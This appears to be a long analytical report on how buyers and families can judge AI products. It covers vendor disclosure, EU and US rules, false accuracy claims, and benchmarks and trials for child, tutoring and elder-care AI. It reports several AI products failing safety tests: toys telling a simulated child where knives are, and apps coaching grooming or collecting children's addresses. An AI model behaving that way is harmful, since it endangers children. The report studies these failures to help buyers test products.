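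Most of these users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, which might also have made the results too favourable. There is some evidence against this. The Department for Business and Trade gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff, who were no less satisfied than the volunteers. But only about 54 of the randomly chosen staff returned a diary, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

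When deciding whether to keep using a tool, an employer should disregard money it has already spent and can't recover. It should consider whether using the tool from now on is worth the trouble and, when the contract ends, whether it is worth the next fee. Employers can easily mistake heavy use for proof that the purchase was right. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that workers' use of AI is closely linked to whether their firms actively encourage it. Usage figures therefore partly reflect managers' own enthusiasm, and if the tool is compulsory, they mostly reflect compliance.

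The same thing can happen to a sceptical manager. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade said they used Copilot less when their colleagues and line managers were hesitant about it. A manager who doubts the tool may discourage staff from using it, see that few do, and conclude that it is useless. The parent and child who each took the other's calm as proof that a toy was safe made a similar mistake.

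None of this research assigned incentives or mandates at random, so nobody can say how much of the 26 minutes is wishful thinking. But an exaggerated figure can do harm if an employer acts on it. In the public sector survey, about 30% of users said generative AI had increased what their employer expected of them. Suppose an assistant saves each person 10 minutes a day, but their employer believes it saves 26 and adds 26 minutes of work. Each person then has 16 minutes more work a day than before, and a reason to keep quiet if colleagues all seem to be coping.

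## What must vendors tell the people who choose, and can it be believed?

A vendor usually knows more about its product than prospective buyers do. The vendor of an AI toy, for example, may know which children the toy misunderstood, what customers complain about most and what the last update broke. Vendors choose how much of this to publish, and they have a reason to hide whatever might lose them a sale. Even so, according to a well-known argument in economics, competition alone should lead them to disclose almost all of it.

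### Why silence should count against a vendor

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made the argument separately in 1981. Suppose that AI tutors range in quality from 0 to 100, with every score equally common. Each vendor knows its own score and can publish it or keep quiet, but can't publish a false one. A school that sees no score might first assume that the tutor is average, at 50. Every vendor with a better score than that now gains by publishing. The vendors that still keep quiet all score below 50, and they average 25. Once schools realise this, every vendor above 25 gains by publishing too, and so on. The cut-off halves each time:

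cut-off after n rounds = 100 × (1/2)ⁿ

In the end, only the very worst vendor has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

The argument assumes that vendors know their own scores, but with AI they often don't. A company that has never tested its toy with four-year-olds has no result to hide, and getting one costs money. If testing costs a vendor as much as ten points of quality are worth to it, all vendors below 20 stay silent. A vendor at exactly 20 does equally well either way, because paying for the test would leave it with 10, which is also the average of the silent vendors.

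Buyers may also fail to draw the conclusion. Suppose that publishing is free, but a share *s* of buyers treat a silent vendor as average, at 50, while the rest correctly work out the average of the silent ones. If vendors care about buyers' average opinion, they keep quiet below a cut-off *c*:

c = s × 50 + (1 − s) × c/2, which gives c = 100s / (1 + s)

If half the buyers are naive, the worst third of vendors keep quiet. Those vendors' tutors average about 17, so the naive buyers trust them 33 points too much.

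People do seem to be somewhat naive about information that others withhold. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple laboratory game. One player knew a secret number and could choose whether to reveal it to the other, who had to guess it. The player with the secret earned more when the guess was high, and the guesser earned more when it was accurate. Players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, but many guessers were not sceptical enough about the withheld numbers. The players with the secret predicted the guessers' behaviour correctly on average, and those who expected less scepticism withheld more.

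Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when people did not get repeated feedback. A hospital that buys dozens of products may learn over time what a missing figure tends to mean, but a daughter who buys one fall sensor in her life doesn't get that chance.

Still, a buyer who treats every silence from a vendor as proof that the product is bad will sometimes undertrust a good one whose maker couldn't afford a study. A column on VoxEU, a website for economists, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". One way is to have every vendor fill in the same form. A parent is unlikely to notice that a brochure never mentions children under five, but would hardly miss "not tested" written beside that age group on a form.

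### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act contains such a list for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how that was measured, and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for the specific groups of people it is meant to be used on. That would help a buyer estimate the user gap, though "where appropriate" gives the provider some room to leave these figures out. The instructions must also cover any changes to the system that the provider has already planned.

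The Act also places duties on the organisation that uses the system, which it calls the deployer. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor how the system works. An employer must tell staff and their representatives before using such a system at work. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private ones to assess beforehand whom the system will affect, how it could harm those people and what the organisation will do if it does.

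These duties are limited to high-risk AI. In schools, that includes AI that decides on admissions, marks pupils' work or monitors pupils during exams. At work, it includes AI that selects job applicants, allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or evaluates their performance. An assistant that summarises emails isn't high-risk merely because an employer bought it, so a law like this would not have helped the British officials with Copilot much.

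None of the three articles applies yet. They were to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that, according to the law firm Cooley, came into force on 27 July 2026. Rules for high-risk systems in education and employment now start on 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into products such as toys or lifts start on 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. A European school that buys an AI grader this winter can ask for the information listed in Article 13, but can't yet demand it under the Act.

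Families are in a weaker position, mostly for reasons unrelated to the delay. Article 3(4), which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, excludes anyone who uses AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity" from the definition of a deployer. A care agency that puts a monitoring system in an old woman's flat can therefore be a deployer, but her son is not one if he buys the same system for her. According to the Act's explanation of the term, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 13*, a system may affect people other than its deployer, but the Act has no name for a relative who chooses on someone else's behalf.

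The exclusion makes sense for the duties, since a parent shouldn't have to keep logs and write an impact assessment before giving a child a tutoring app. But the Act uses the same term to define who has the duties and who has the right to information, so the son in the example has neither. He may still benefit from instructions written for care agencies if the vendor puts them in the box or on its website. The Act also requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, which is useful to his mother but doesn't help him judge whether the system works.

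### American hospitals are losing their label

Hospitals in the United States have had the most detailed legal right to information about the AI they buy. Since January 2025, certified patient-record software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show its users 31 facts about that tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its risks and limits, the data it learned from, its performance and how the developer will maintain it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* reports that developers also had to disclose whether the tool had been tested externally, so a vendor without such tests had to say so.

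Such a label would have only partly helped hospitals assess the first version of Epic's sepsis model. It could have shown that nobody outside the company had tested the model, which was a good reason for doubt. But it would also have shown Epic's own flattering results.

The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that certifies this software, had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removes only 14 and revises seven. The agency still dropped this requirement, and developers also no longer have to manage the risks of these tools as a condition of certification.

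ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and anti-discrimination rules. It expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). That total includes the rule's other cuts, so it doesn't show what the labels cost.

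The first argument is weaker than it looks, because it concerns the wrong readers. It is no surprise that a user, such as a nurse on a night shift, doesn't stop to read about training data. A large majority of the public comments opposed dropping the label, and some commenters pointed out that its real readers are the people who govern, buy and check a hospital's software. These people are the proxy deployers. To show that the label was useless, ONC would have needed evidence that purchasing committees ignored it too.

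The other safeguards don't replace this disclosure requirement. Nonalgorithmic notes that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools rely on characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce the resulting risk. Hospitals must still find this out, but developers now have one fewer obligation to tell them.

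A hospital can write the 31 items into its contract, and Nonalgorithmic advises asking for them again with every update. A large university system can insist, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the standard terms. In *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 71 people who build, sell or buy products that use large language models. They found that organisations sometimes rely on a supplier without trusting it, because they have little choice. They also suggest that reliance is likely to be badly calibrated where buyers have little power or don't know who supplied what.

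### Other American rules

The federal government has given itself some of the rights that it is taking from hospitals. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to seek contract terms that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. Under such a term, the vendor would have had to warn the San Diego school board about its grading tool. In memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, OMB told agencies that buy large language models to obtain the vendor's rules on acceptable use, a card describing the model, system or data, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. These rules bind federal agencies, so a school district benefits only if vendors publish the same documents for everyone.

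States can set conditions for their own purchases. Bellwether's *State Education Agency Resource Guide* (2026) notes that federal efforts to override state AI laws exempt what states buy and use. It recommends that states have every vendor fill in a standard template covering how the company defines a good answer, whether it repeats its tests when the model or the instructions change, and whether experts have checked the output. State education agencies usually lack the staff to examine vendors' claims in depth, but if a state negotiates one contract for all its districts, it at least has to examine those claims only once.

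Colorado's 2024 AI law was an early attempt to make developers document high-risk systems for the organisations that deploy them, but the legislature delayed it before it took effect. Other state laws mostly aim to inform the person who talks to the AI. Since January 2026, for example, Texas has required government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

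Two California laws, both in force since January 2026, do require disclosures that parents can read. Operators of companion chatbots must warn that the chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, and must publish their procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Developers of generative AI must post a summary of their training data. But the warning is the same for good and bad companions, and few parents could work out from a list of datasets whether a chatbot will correctly interpret what their child says. No general law in the United States or the EU entitles parents to see how a companion app performed with children.

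### What the voluntary forms ask for

Much of what vendors disclose is voluntary, and several organisations have designed forms for it. The oldest form in common use is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed in 2019. It has sections for the model's details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. The factors include groups of people and recording conditions, and vendors are supposed to break down the results by these factors. A model card for speech recognition could therefore report separate error rates for adults and small children.

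The large AI companies now publish much longer documents, often called system cards, about their latest models. These can be very informative about the base model, but they don't cover anything a toymaker adds when it puts that model in a toy bear. Balayn and colleagues describe chains in which one company supplies training data, another supplies the base model, a third adapts it and a fourth sells the finished service. Each company is a buyer as well as a seller, so the vendor may also be relying on a supplier's card.

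The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that the city of San José started, offers a form for the finished product, called the AI FactSheet. Vendors use it to describe the system's purpose, training and test data, inputs and outputs, performance, bias and robustness, and how they update it. They also describe the conditions in which the system works best and those in which it works poorly. The information about poor conditions is probably the most useful to a buyer, because vendors rarely volunteer it in a demonstration. But a vendor can report performance for any group of people it chooses.

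In health care, the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has designed a card on which developers report more about results. They list the intended users and patients, uses to avoid, known risks and biases, funding and maintenance plans. They also give a result for each of usefulness, fairness and safety, and describe the test and data behind it. A buyer can then check whether the patients in the test resemble its own. This card may become more important now that the federal label is gone, but developers don't have to fill it in.

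Schools have certifications instead. The nonprofit Digital Promise certifies products as responsibly designed based on what the company submits about matters such as bias and data protection. To judge whether a product improves learning, American schools often use the four tiers of evidence in the Every Student Succeeds Act. The first tier requires a good randomised trial, the second a good comparison of similar groups, and the third a correlation that accounts for other differences between pupils. The fourth requires only a research-based explanation of why the product should work and some effort to study its effects.

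Bellwether recommends the third and fourth tiers for AI tools that change quickly, because they are more flexible. The third is a reasonable compromise, but the fourth seems too lenient, because nearly every AI tutor has a plausible explanation of why it should work, including the one in Tennessee that slowed pupils down without improving their learning.

| Form | Who supplies the evidence | Finished product? | Results for intended users? |
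|---|---|---|---|
| Model or system card | Developer of the base model | Usually not | By group in the original design, seldom for a vendor's own users |
| AI FactSheet | Vendor | Yes | Only if the vendor chooses to include them |
| Coalition for Health AI card | Developer | Yes | Yes, with a description of the test data |
| Evidence tiers 1 to 3 | Researchers or vendor | Yes, though perhaps an older version | Yes, for pupils |
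| Evidence tier 4 | Vendor | Not necessarily | No |
| Common Sense Media's risk ratings | Independent testers | Yes | From adults posing as children |

Families can easily use only the first and last of these. The others are meant for organisations, although a parent could ask a vendor whether it has filled one in for a school.

### Claims that did not hold up

Unravelling also assumes that vendors can't lie. They can, and the main deterrent is the risk that somebody checks. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had put its accuracy on general text at 53%, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. The FTC said that the detector was trained only on academic writing, although the company offered it for blog posts and other web pages. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy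 claims without reliable evidence.

A detector can work on one kind of text and fail on another, so a buyer who saw "98%" needed to ask what texts it was tested on. In terms of the first section's equation, such a claim hides a user gap.

Evolv Technologies sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons. The FTC counted more than 800 American schools that had them. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had made false claims about how well the scanners detected weapons while ignoring harmless objects. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and a student used it to stab another student. The school reportedly changed the sensitivity afterward, and half the alarms were then false. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said the case concerned its past marketing and not the effectiveness of its technology.

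The two errors are connected, since a scanner set to react to more objects will usually find more knives but also stop more laptops. A vendor can therefore quote an excellent detection rate from one setting and an excellent false alarm rate from another. A school needs both rates at the setting it will use.

The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four large hospitals in the state used it. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning that its summaries almost never contained a serious invention. The attorney general concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without a fine, agreeing to explain to customers how it defines and calculates such figures.

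Simple arithmetic could have made a hospital suspicious. If *n* independent checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. To support a claim of less than 1 in 100,000, somebody would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no serious errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. The company might have had a faster method, but a buyer should have asked what it was.

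All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The cases came after customers had bought the products, and three cases do not show how many other claims are false. Regulators tend to pursue claims that contain a number because they can test it, so a vendor that only calls its tutor "trusted by educators" runs much less risk.

Officials sometimes know about problems and don't tell other buyers. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is testing the use of AI in six states to decide whether it will pay for certain treatments. In the first three months, the agency in charge sent four of its six AI vendors compliance demands over late decisions, denials that seemed wrong and an online portal that wasn't ready. It didn't announce the demands, so an insurer considering the same vendors that spring could not have found out about them.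 They became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records, according to Nonalgorithmic.

According to the records, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the share approved to 84%. Clinicians thus approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. If the AI's job was only to approve the easy requests and refer the rest to a person, many of those referrals weren't mistakes. But the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denied treatment, so it matters how often clinicians disagreed with the AI.

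### Promises that cost the vendor money

Grossman's 1981 article also discussed warranties, which can convince buyers who can't check a claim. For example, a seller of unreliable fridges can't afford to promise free repairs for ten years. Bellwether suggests a similar contract for schools, in which part of the vendor's pay depends on results.

Suppose a school lets a vendor choose between $20 per pupil and $8 per pupil plus $20 for each pupil who reaches an agreed goal. The second contract is worth $24 per pupil to the vendor if it expects 80% of pupils to reach the goal, but only $14 if it expects 30%. The two contracts are worth the same at 60%, so a vendor's refusal of the second is some evidence that it expects a lower success rate than that, whatever its brochure claims.

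The contract has to set a goal that pupils would not reach anyway. If 60% would have reached it without a tutor, the vendor breaks even with a useless one. The contract also has to require a fair amount of use, or the vendor can blame the school for bad results. Bellwether recommends separate figures for pupils with disabilities, English learners and pupils who are behind, which makes it harder for a vendor to earn its bonus from the pupils who are easiest to teach. A family can't negotiate these terms, but a long trial with a full refund has a little of the same effect.

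### Do labels help people choose?

There is little evidence on AI labels, and most of it is about whether people like them. In 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues published *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, a study with 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. Labels certifying an AI as trustworthy increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it, whether the stakes were low or high. The study didn't test whether the label helped anyone tell a good AI from a bad one. If vendors could get such a label easily, it would lead to overtrust.

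Detailed disclosure can still obscure bad results. In a later experiment, *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin required players to report their secret number truthfully but let them make the report as complicated as they liked, for example by giving a long sum to add up. Players chose complicated reports more than half the time and benefited from doing so, because the people reading the reports made systematic mistakes. A vendor can legally do the same by placing a bad result deep in a long document. In a February letter to ONC about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the hospital label to a nutrition label, which appeals to people partly because it always lists fat content in the same place.

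No published experiment seems to have tested whether any of these forms leads people to choose a better AI for somebody else. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving some parents a one-page form and others the usual product page, asking each to choose among five toys, and comparing their choices with how the toys later do with children. For now, the case for disclosure rests on known errors that particular facts could correct.

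### Six disclosures worth asking for

Each item below addresses an error from the earlier sections. The vendor should have to write "not tested" where it has no result, so that missing results are easy to see.

| Disclosure | What the vendor should state | Error it would reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Results for the intended users | How many people like the user took part, their ages, language and speech, and how often the product failed them | Assuming that it works for a child or a parent as it did for the buyer |
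| Results for the finished product | Tests with the vendor's own filters, instructions and voice system, and the name of the base model | Trusting a toy because the model inside it is good |
| Long conversations | Failure rates after, say, 5, 30 and 60 minutes | Judging from the first few minutes, when guardrails tend to work best |
| Evidence about the AI feature | The version tested, the date and what the testers compared it with | Crediting the AI with an older product's results |
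| Known failures | What goes wrong, how often and in which conditions, including harmless but baffling mistakes | Overtrust after a clean trial, or undertrust after one silly answer |
| Changes since testing | Every change of model, filter or instructions since the tests, and whether the vendor repeated them | Relying on results that are too good or too bad for the current version |

Vendors should report sample sizes with their numbers. If a vendor reports no unsuitable answers in 30 conversations with children, its product could still give one in every ten conversations. If it reports none in 3,000, the rate is probably below one in a thousand.

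Small companies will object to the cost of testing with real children or with people who have dementia, which for some products could be more than they earn in a year. But the second, fifth and sixth items mostly require a vendor to write down what it already knows, and it can truthfully enter "not tested" for the others at no cost. A parent who sees that entry beside "children aged 3 to 5" for a toy marketed for three-year-olds learns something that would not have been on the box.

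## Which tests would show how an AI will do for this user?

A vendor can replace "not tested" with a result by running one of five kinds of test. A buyer who doesn't want to rely on the vendor's claims can run them too. The table starts with the kind furthest from real use.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of the base model | Weaknesses the product may inherit | The vendor's instructions, filters and voice system | Anyone can read published scores |
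| Scripted test of the finished product | How it handles known risks | What real users say, and how often | Vendors, consumer groups, schools; a parent on a small scale |
| Simulated users | Behaviour in many long conversations, including dangerous ones | Mumbling, confusion, impatience | Vendors and researchers |
| Supervised trial with real users | Whether it understands them and they accept it | Rare or late failures, modest benefits | Schools, care agencies, employers; a family for one person |
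| Randomised trial | Whether users end up better off than without it | Effects on people unlike those in the trial | Large employers, large vendors, governments, groups of schools |

Inexpensive tests are worth doing first. In PIRG's tests, some toys told an adult posing as a child where to find knives. That answer is enough to reject a toy without a trial with real children.

### What can a benchmark of the base model tell a buyer?

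A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or scenarios with a rule for scoring the answers. Several recent ones concern children. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on scenarios for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17 and found serious safety gaps. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise a risk to a child before it turns into open harm.

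The scores depend heavily on whether the model is told that the user is a child. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask and put them to 13 models. Another AI marked the answers from 1 to 5. When nothing indicated that a child was asking, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. When a separate instruction gave the child's age range, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98.

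Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports a similar result from KORA, a project that measures how safe AI is for children. The average model failed nearly half of the scenarios, but every model did better when told the child's age, by 26 points on average. A parent who rejects a toy because its base model scored badly by default may be trusting it too little, since the vendor may have added that line. Relying on the 4.98 means assuming that the vendor added the line.

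Newer models weren't always safer in KORA's test. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 both scored lower than GPT-5.2, so "now with the latest model" on a box is not evidence of safety.

Benchmarks can also uncover faults that few parents would think to look for. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be harming the child. About a quarter told the child to turn to a parent or relative without making sure that person was safe.

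Tutoring benchmarks mostly score single replies. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge whether a tutor spots a pupil's mistake, locates it, and gives guidance the pupil can act on. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.88%, ChatGPT 5.5 Instant 80.75%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 80.13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 74.00%. The first three are within three points of each other, which is too close for a school to choose between them on these scores, especially since each vendor will add its own instructions.

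Good replies are also hard to recognise in a demonstration. In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025), replies that pressed the pupil for accuracy got higher ratings for teaching quality, while politer replies got slightly lower ones. The ratings did not measure what pupils learned.

Nothing comparable seems to exist for companions or monitors for older people, so a daughter choosing a robot for her mother lacks even this indirect evidence.

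### Is it the version the user will get?

Researchers usually test a model through its API, the developer interface, because a program can send it thousands of questions that way. Most people instead use a website or an app, where the company may add instructions, filters, memory and web search.

This difference led to a dispute around the American elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI products, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The share was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Claude's maker Anthropic objected that some safeguards may have been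 inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection was reasonable, and trying the web interface was the right way to answer it. Meta had gone further after an earlier test of its Llama 2 model. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public uses a different product, Meta AI, which mostly referred people to election authorities when Meta asked it the same questions.

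But the API matters too, because other companies build products on it. For a child with a talking toy, testing the model company's own website could be as misleading as testing the API was for Meta's users. The tester has to know which product the user will have.

A buyer can't safely assume that either the API or the chat interface always gives better answers. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, but the difference varied widely. On a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points worse in the chat interface. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but lost to it in the chat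 interface, so a buyer relying on the API scores would have picked the model that did worse on that test in chat.

Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding publicly circulated copies of the chat interfaces' instructions to the API questions, but its average size fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. They couldn't confirm that the same model was answering by both routes, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models. A buyer can't confirm this either, which is a good reason to test the product itself.

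How someone accesses an AI can also change the sources behind its answers. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, Gemini combined three or more types of source in 69.9% of its answers through the API but only 19.0% in its consumer interface.

A test can go out of date within weeks. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns in which an AI posed as a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 did somewhat worse in the chat interface. The paper also compares its October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5's API with those of another test from August, in which harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name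 was the same.

### Scripted tests of finished products

*We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, KORA's follow-up to its benchmark, tested 11 apps that children use. An AI posing as a child talked to each app through its ordinary interface, with default settings, and another AI graded the conversations. The simulated child could react to what the app said, so the test goes somewhat beyond a script. Of 1,144 conversations, 47% failed. Ten apps took down a child's full name, address and school routine without cautioning the child, and seven coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. Apps built for school did better than companion apps and general assistants.

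KORA also checked 22 features that a parent could inspect, such as the sign-up process, account settings and privacy policy. The apps looked safer on these features than in their conversations. A parent who reads every setting but never talks to the app would probably trust it too much.

KORA tested default settings because those are what many children get. A parent who has set up a child's account needs a test of that kind of account. Common Sense Media tested Google's AI search features on accounts for ages 11 and 15 with SafeSearch on. According to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026), the testers ran more than 2,600 searches, and the features failed all five of the report's limits on severe harm. AI Mode, one of the features, completed whole homework assignments.

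Vendors can easily do some of this testing. KORA offers its benchmark free and says that adding it to an app should take less than an hour. The company Pebble switched to another base model partly because of its KORA results, then revised its instructions and ran the test again. That is a good use of a benchmark, but a vendor that keeps revising until it passes a public test may improve its score more than its product. Buyers therefore also need results from questions the vendor has not seen.

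### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

A simulated user can hold thousands of long conversations overnight. It can also bring up subjects such as self-harm, which nobody should ask a real ten-year-old to do for a test. But it is unclear how closely its conversations resemble those of real people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks, in which they played customers of an airline or a shop dealing with an AI assistant. Each simulated user was scored from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched the people's behaviour and opinions. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people matched one another at 92.7.

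The simulated users were too easy to serve. They gave all their information at once, were seldom unsure, and quietly tried something else when the assistant made a mistake instead of complaining as a person would. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated it too generously. The daughter who types a complete case into her father's health chatbot likewise leaves out difficulties that the test should include.

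Models that were more capable overall weren't reliably better at imitating people. Information about real users helps more. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared simulated users with 909 conversations between people and AI in maths tutoring and document writing. When the simulated users had profiles describing a person's background and writing style, their ratings of the assistants correlated with people's ratings at about 0.7. That is enough to sort ten AI tutors into better and worse, but not to estimate how often one of them will confuse a particular pupil. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also recommends basing simulated users on real behaviour and checking the results with people.

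Adults are probably the easiest users to simulate, since models have learned from so much of their writing. A simulated four-year-old or a simulated man with dementia could be much less like the real person. KORA acknowledges that its AI may not talk as children do, and that its short conversations miss effects that might appear over weeks of use. Simulated patients also predicted real people's results poorly in the British medical trial. Testing a product with a simulated child can reveal problems for the vendor to fix, but the vendor still has to try a product that passes with real children.

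### What do real users add?

Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* why Khan Academy now relies mainly on live experiments to improve its AI tutor, Khanmigo. In these experiments, the platform randomly assigns each conversation a version of the tutor for a week or two. Khan Academy's written tests covered one reply at a time, so they couldn't show what a pupil did next. They were also small (one had only 63 examples), and the tutor soon scored so high on many of them that they could no longer detect improvements.

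One of these experiments reduced the guidance that a maths-checking program passed to the tutor. The tutor gave away the final answer about 86% less often, which a written test could have detected. But pupils' active engagement fell by 18%, apparently because more of them kept asking for the answer. Pupils also find new ways to coax answers out of the tutor after a change, so some of the gain disappears. Udeshi and colleagues have run more than 40 experiments in five months, and say the results still often contradict their intuition.

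These live experiments are randomised, but they compare one version of Khanmigo with another, so they don't show a school whether pupils learn more with the tutor than without it. The experiments also rely partly on AI judges, and the judge that checks for maths errors misses 41% of them.

The technology company Nava tested a chatbot that helps caseworkers answer questions about benefits in two ways. In a randomised trial, 125 caseworkers answered invented questions based on real experiences, so that researchers could measure how seeing AI-generated answers affected accuracy. Then 61 caseworkers used the chatbot in their work for 14 weeks, which could show whether they would open it with a client waiting. A large employer could copy this design at moderate cost.

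### How many trials without a failure are enough?

The 3/n rule used earlier to check the claim about hospital summaries is an approximation, and it sets the limit too high for very small samples. The exact limit is the failure rate *p* at which *n* independent conversations would all be clean only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
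|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A parent who has had 20 good conversations with a toy can't rule out that it fails in one conversation out of seven. Even a professional test can include too few conversations to measure a single risk well. KORA tested each app with four conversations per risk, so an app that passed all four on grooming could still fail about half the time. Its overall result for an app is more reliable because it is based on 104 conversations.

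Twenty questions in one sitting aren't 20 independent trials, because each answer depends on the conversation so far. Repeating a short trial also won't detect failures that occur only late in a conversation. If a toy's filters fail after 40 minutes, 300 five-minute conversations could all be clean. To show that such failures probably occur in no more than 1% of long conversations, a tester would need 300 clean conversations of at least 40 minutes each. That would take at least 200 hours, which is feasible for a vendor but not for a parent.

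### How often is a fall alarm right?

Suppose a detector catches 95% of falls and gives one false alarm every ten days, and its wearer falls once in 180 days. Over those 180 days, the family can expect:

- real alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false alarms: 180 / 10 = 18
- share of alarms that are right: 0.95 / (0.95 + 18) ≈ 5%

So 19 alarms in 20 are false, although the detector misses only one fall in 20. Detecting every fall would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 5% to 5.3%, while halving the false alarms would nearly double it. The share also depends on how often the wearer falls. For a man who falls once a month, about 24% of the same device's alarms would be real, so his daughter's good review may not apply to a neighbour who falls less often.

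The detector can still be useful if only 5% of its alarms are real falls. If checking an alarm takes one phone call, 18 unnecessary calls in six months may be worth making to find someone on the floor. But if each alarm sends a neighbour across town at night, people will soon stop responding.

A family can measure the false alarm rate in a month's trial, since it should see about three false alarms. It can't measure the 95% detection rate, because there is about an 85% chance that this wearer won't fall at all that month. As the table above shows, the detector would have to catch 59 falls out of 59 before the family could be confident that it misses no more than 5%. At one fall every 180 days, that would take 29 years. A care provider with 118 similar clients could expect 59 falls in three months, provided it also learned of the falls that the detector missed.

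### How many pupils does it take to detect learning?

Suppose a tutor raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false positive. If chance decides which individual pupils get the tutor, each group needs:

2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.2² ≈ 393 pupils

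The 1.960 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pupils.

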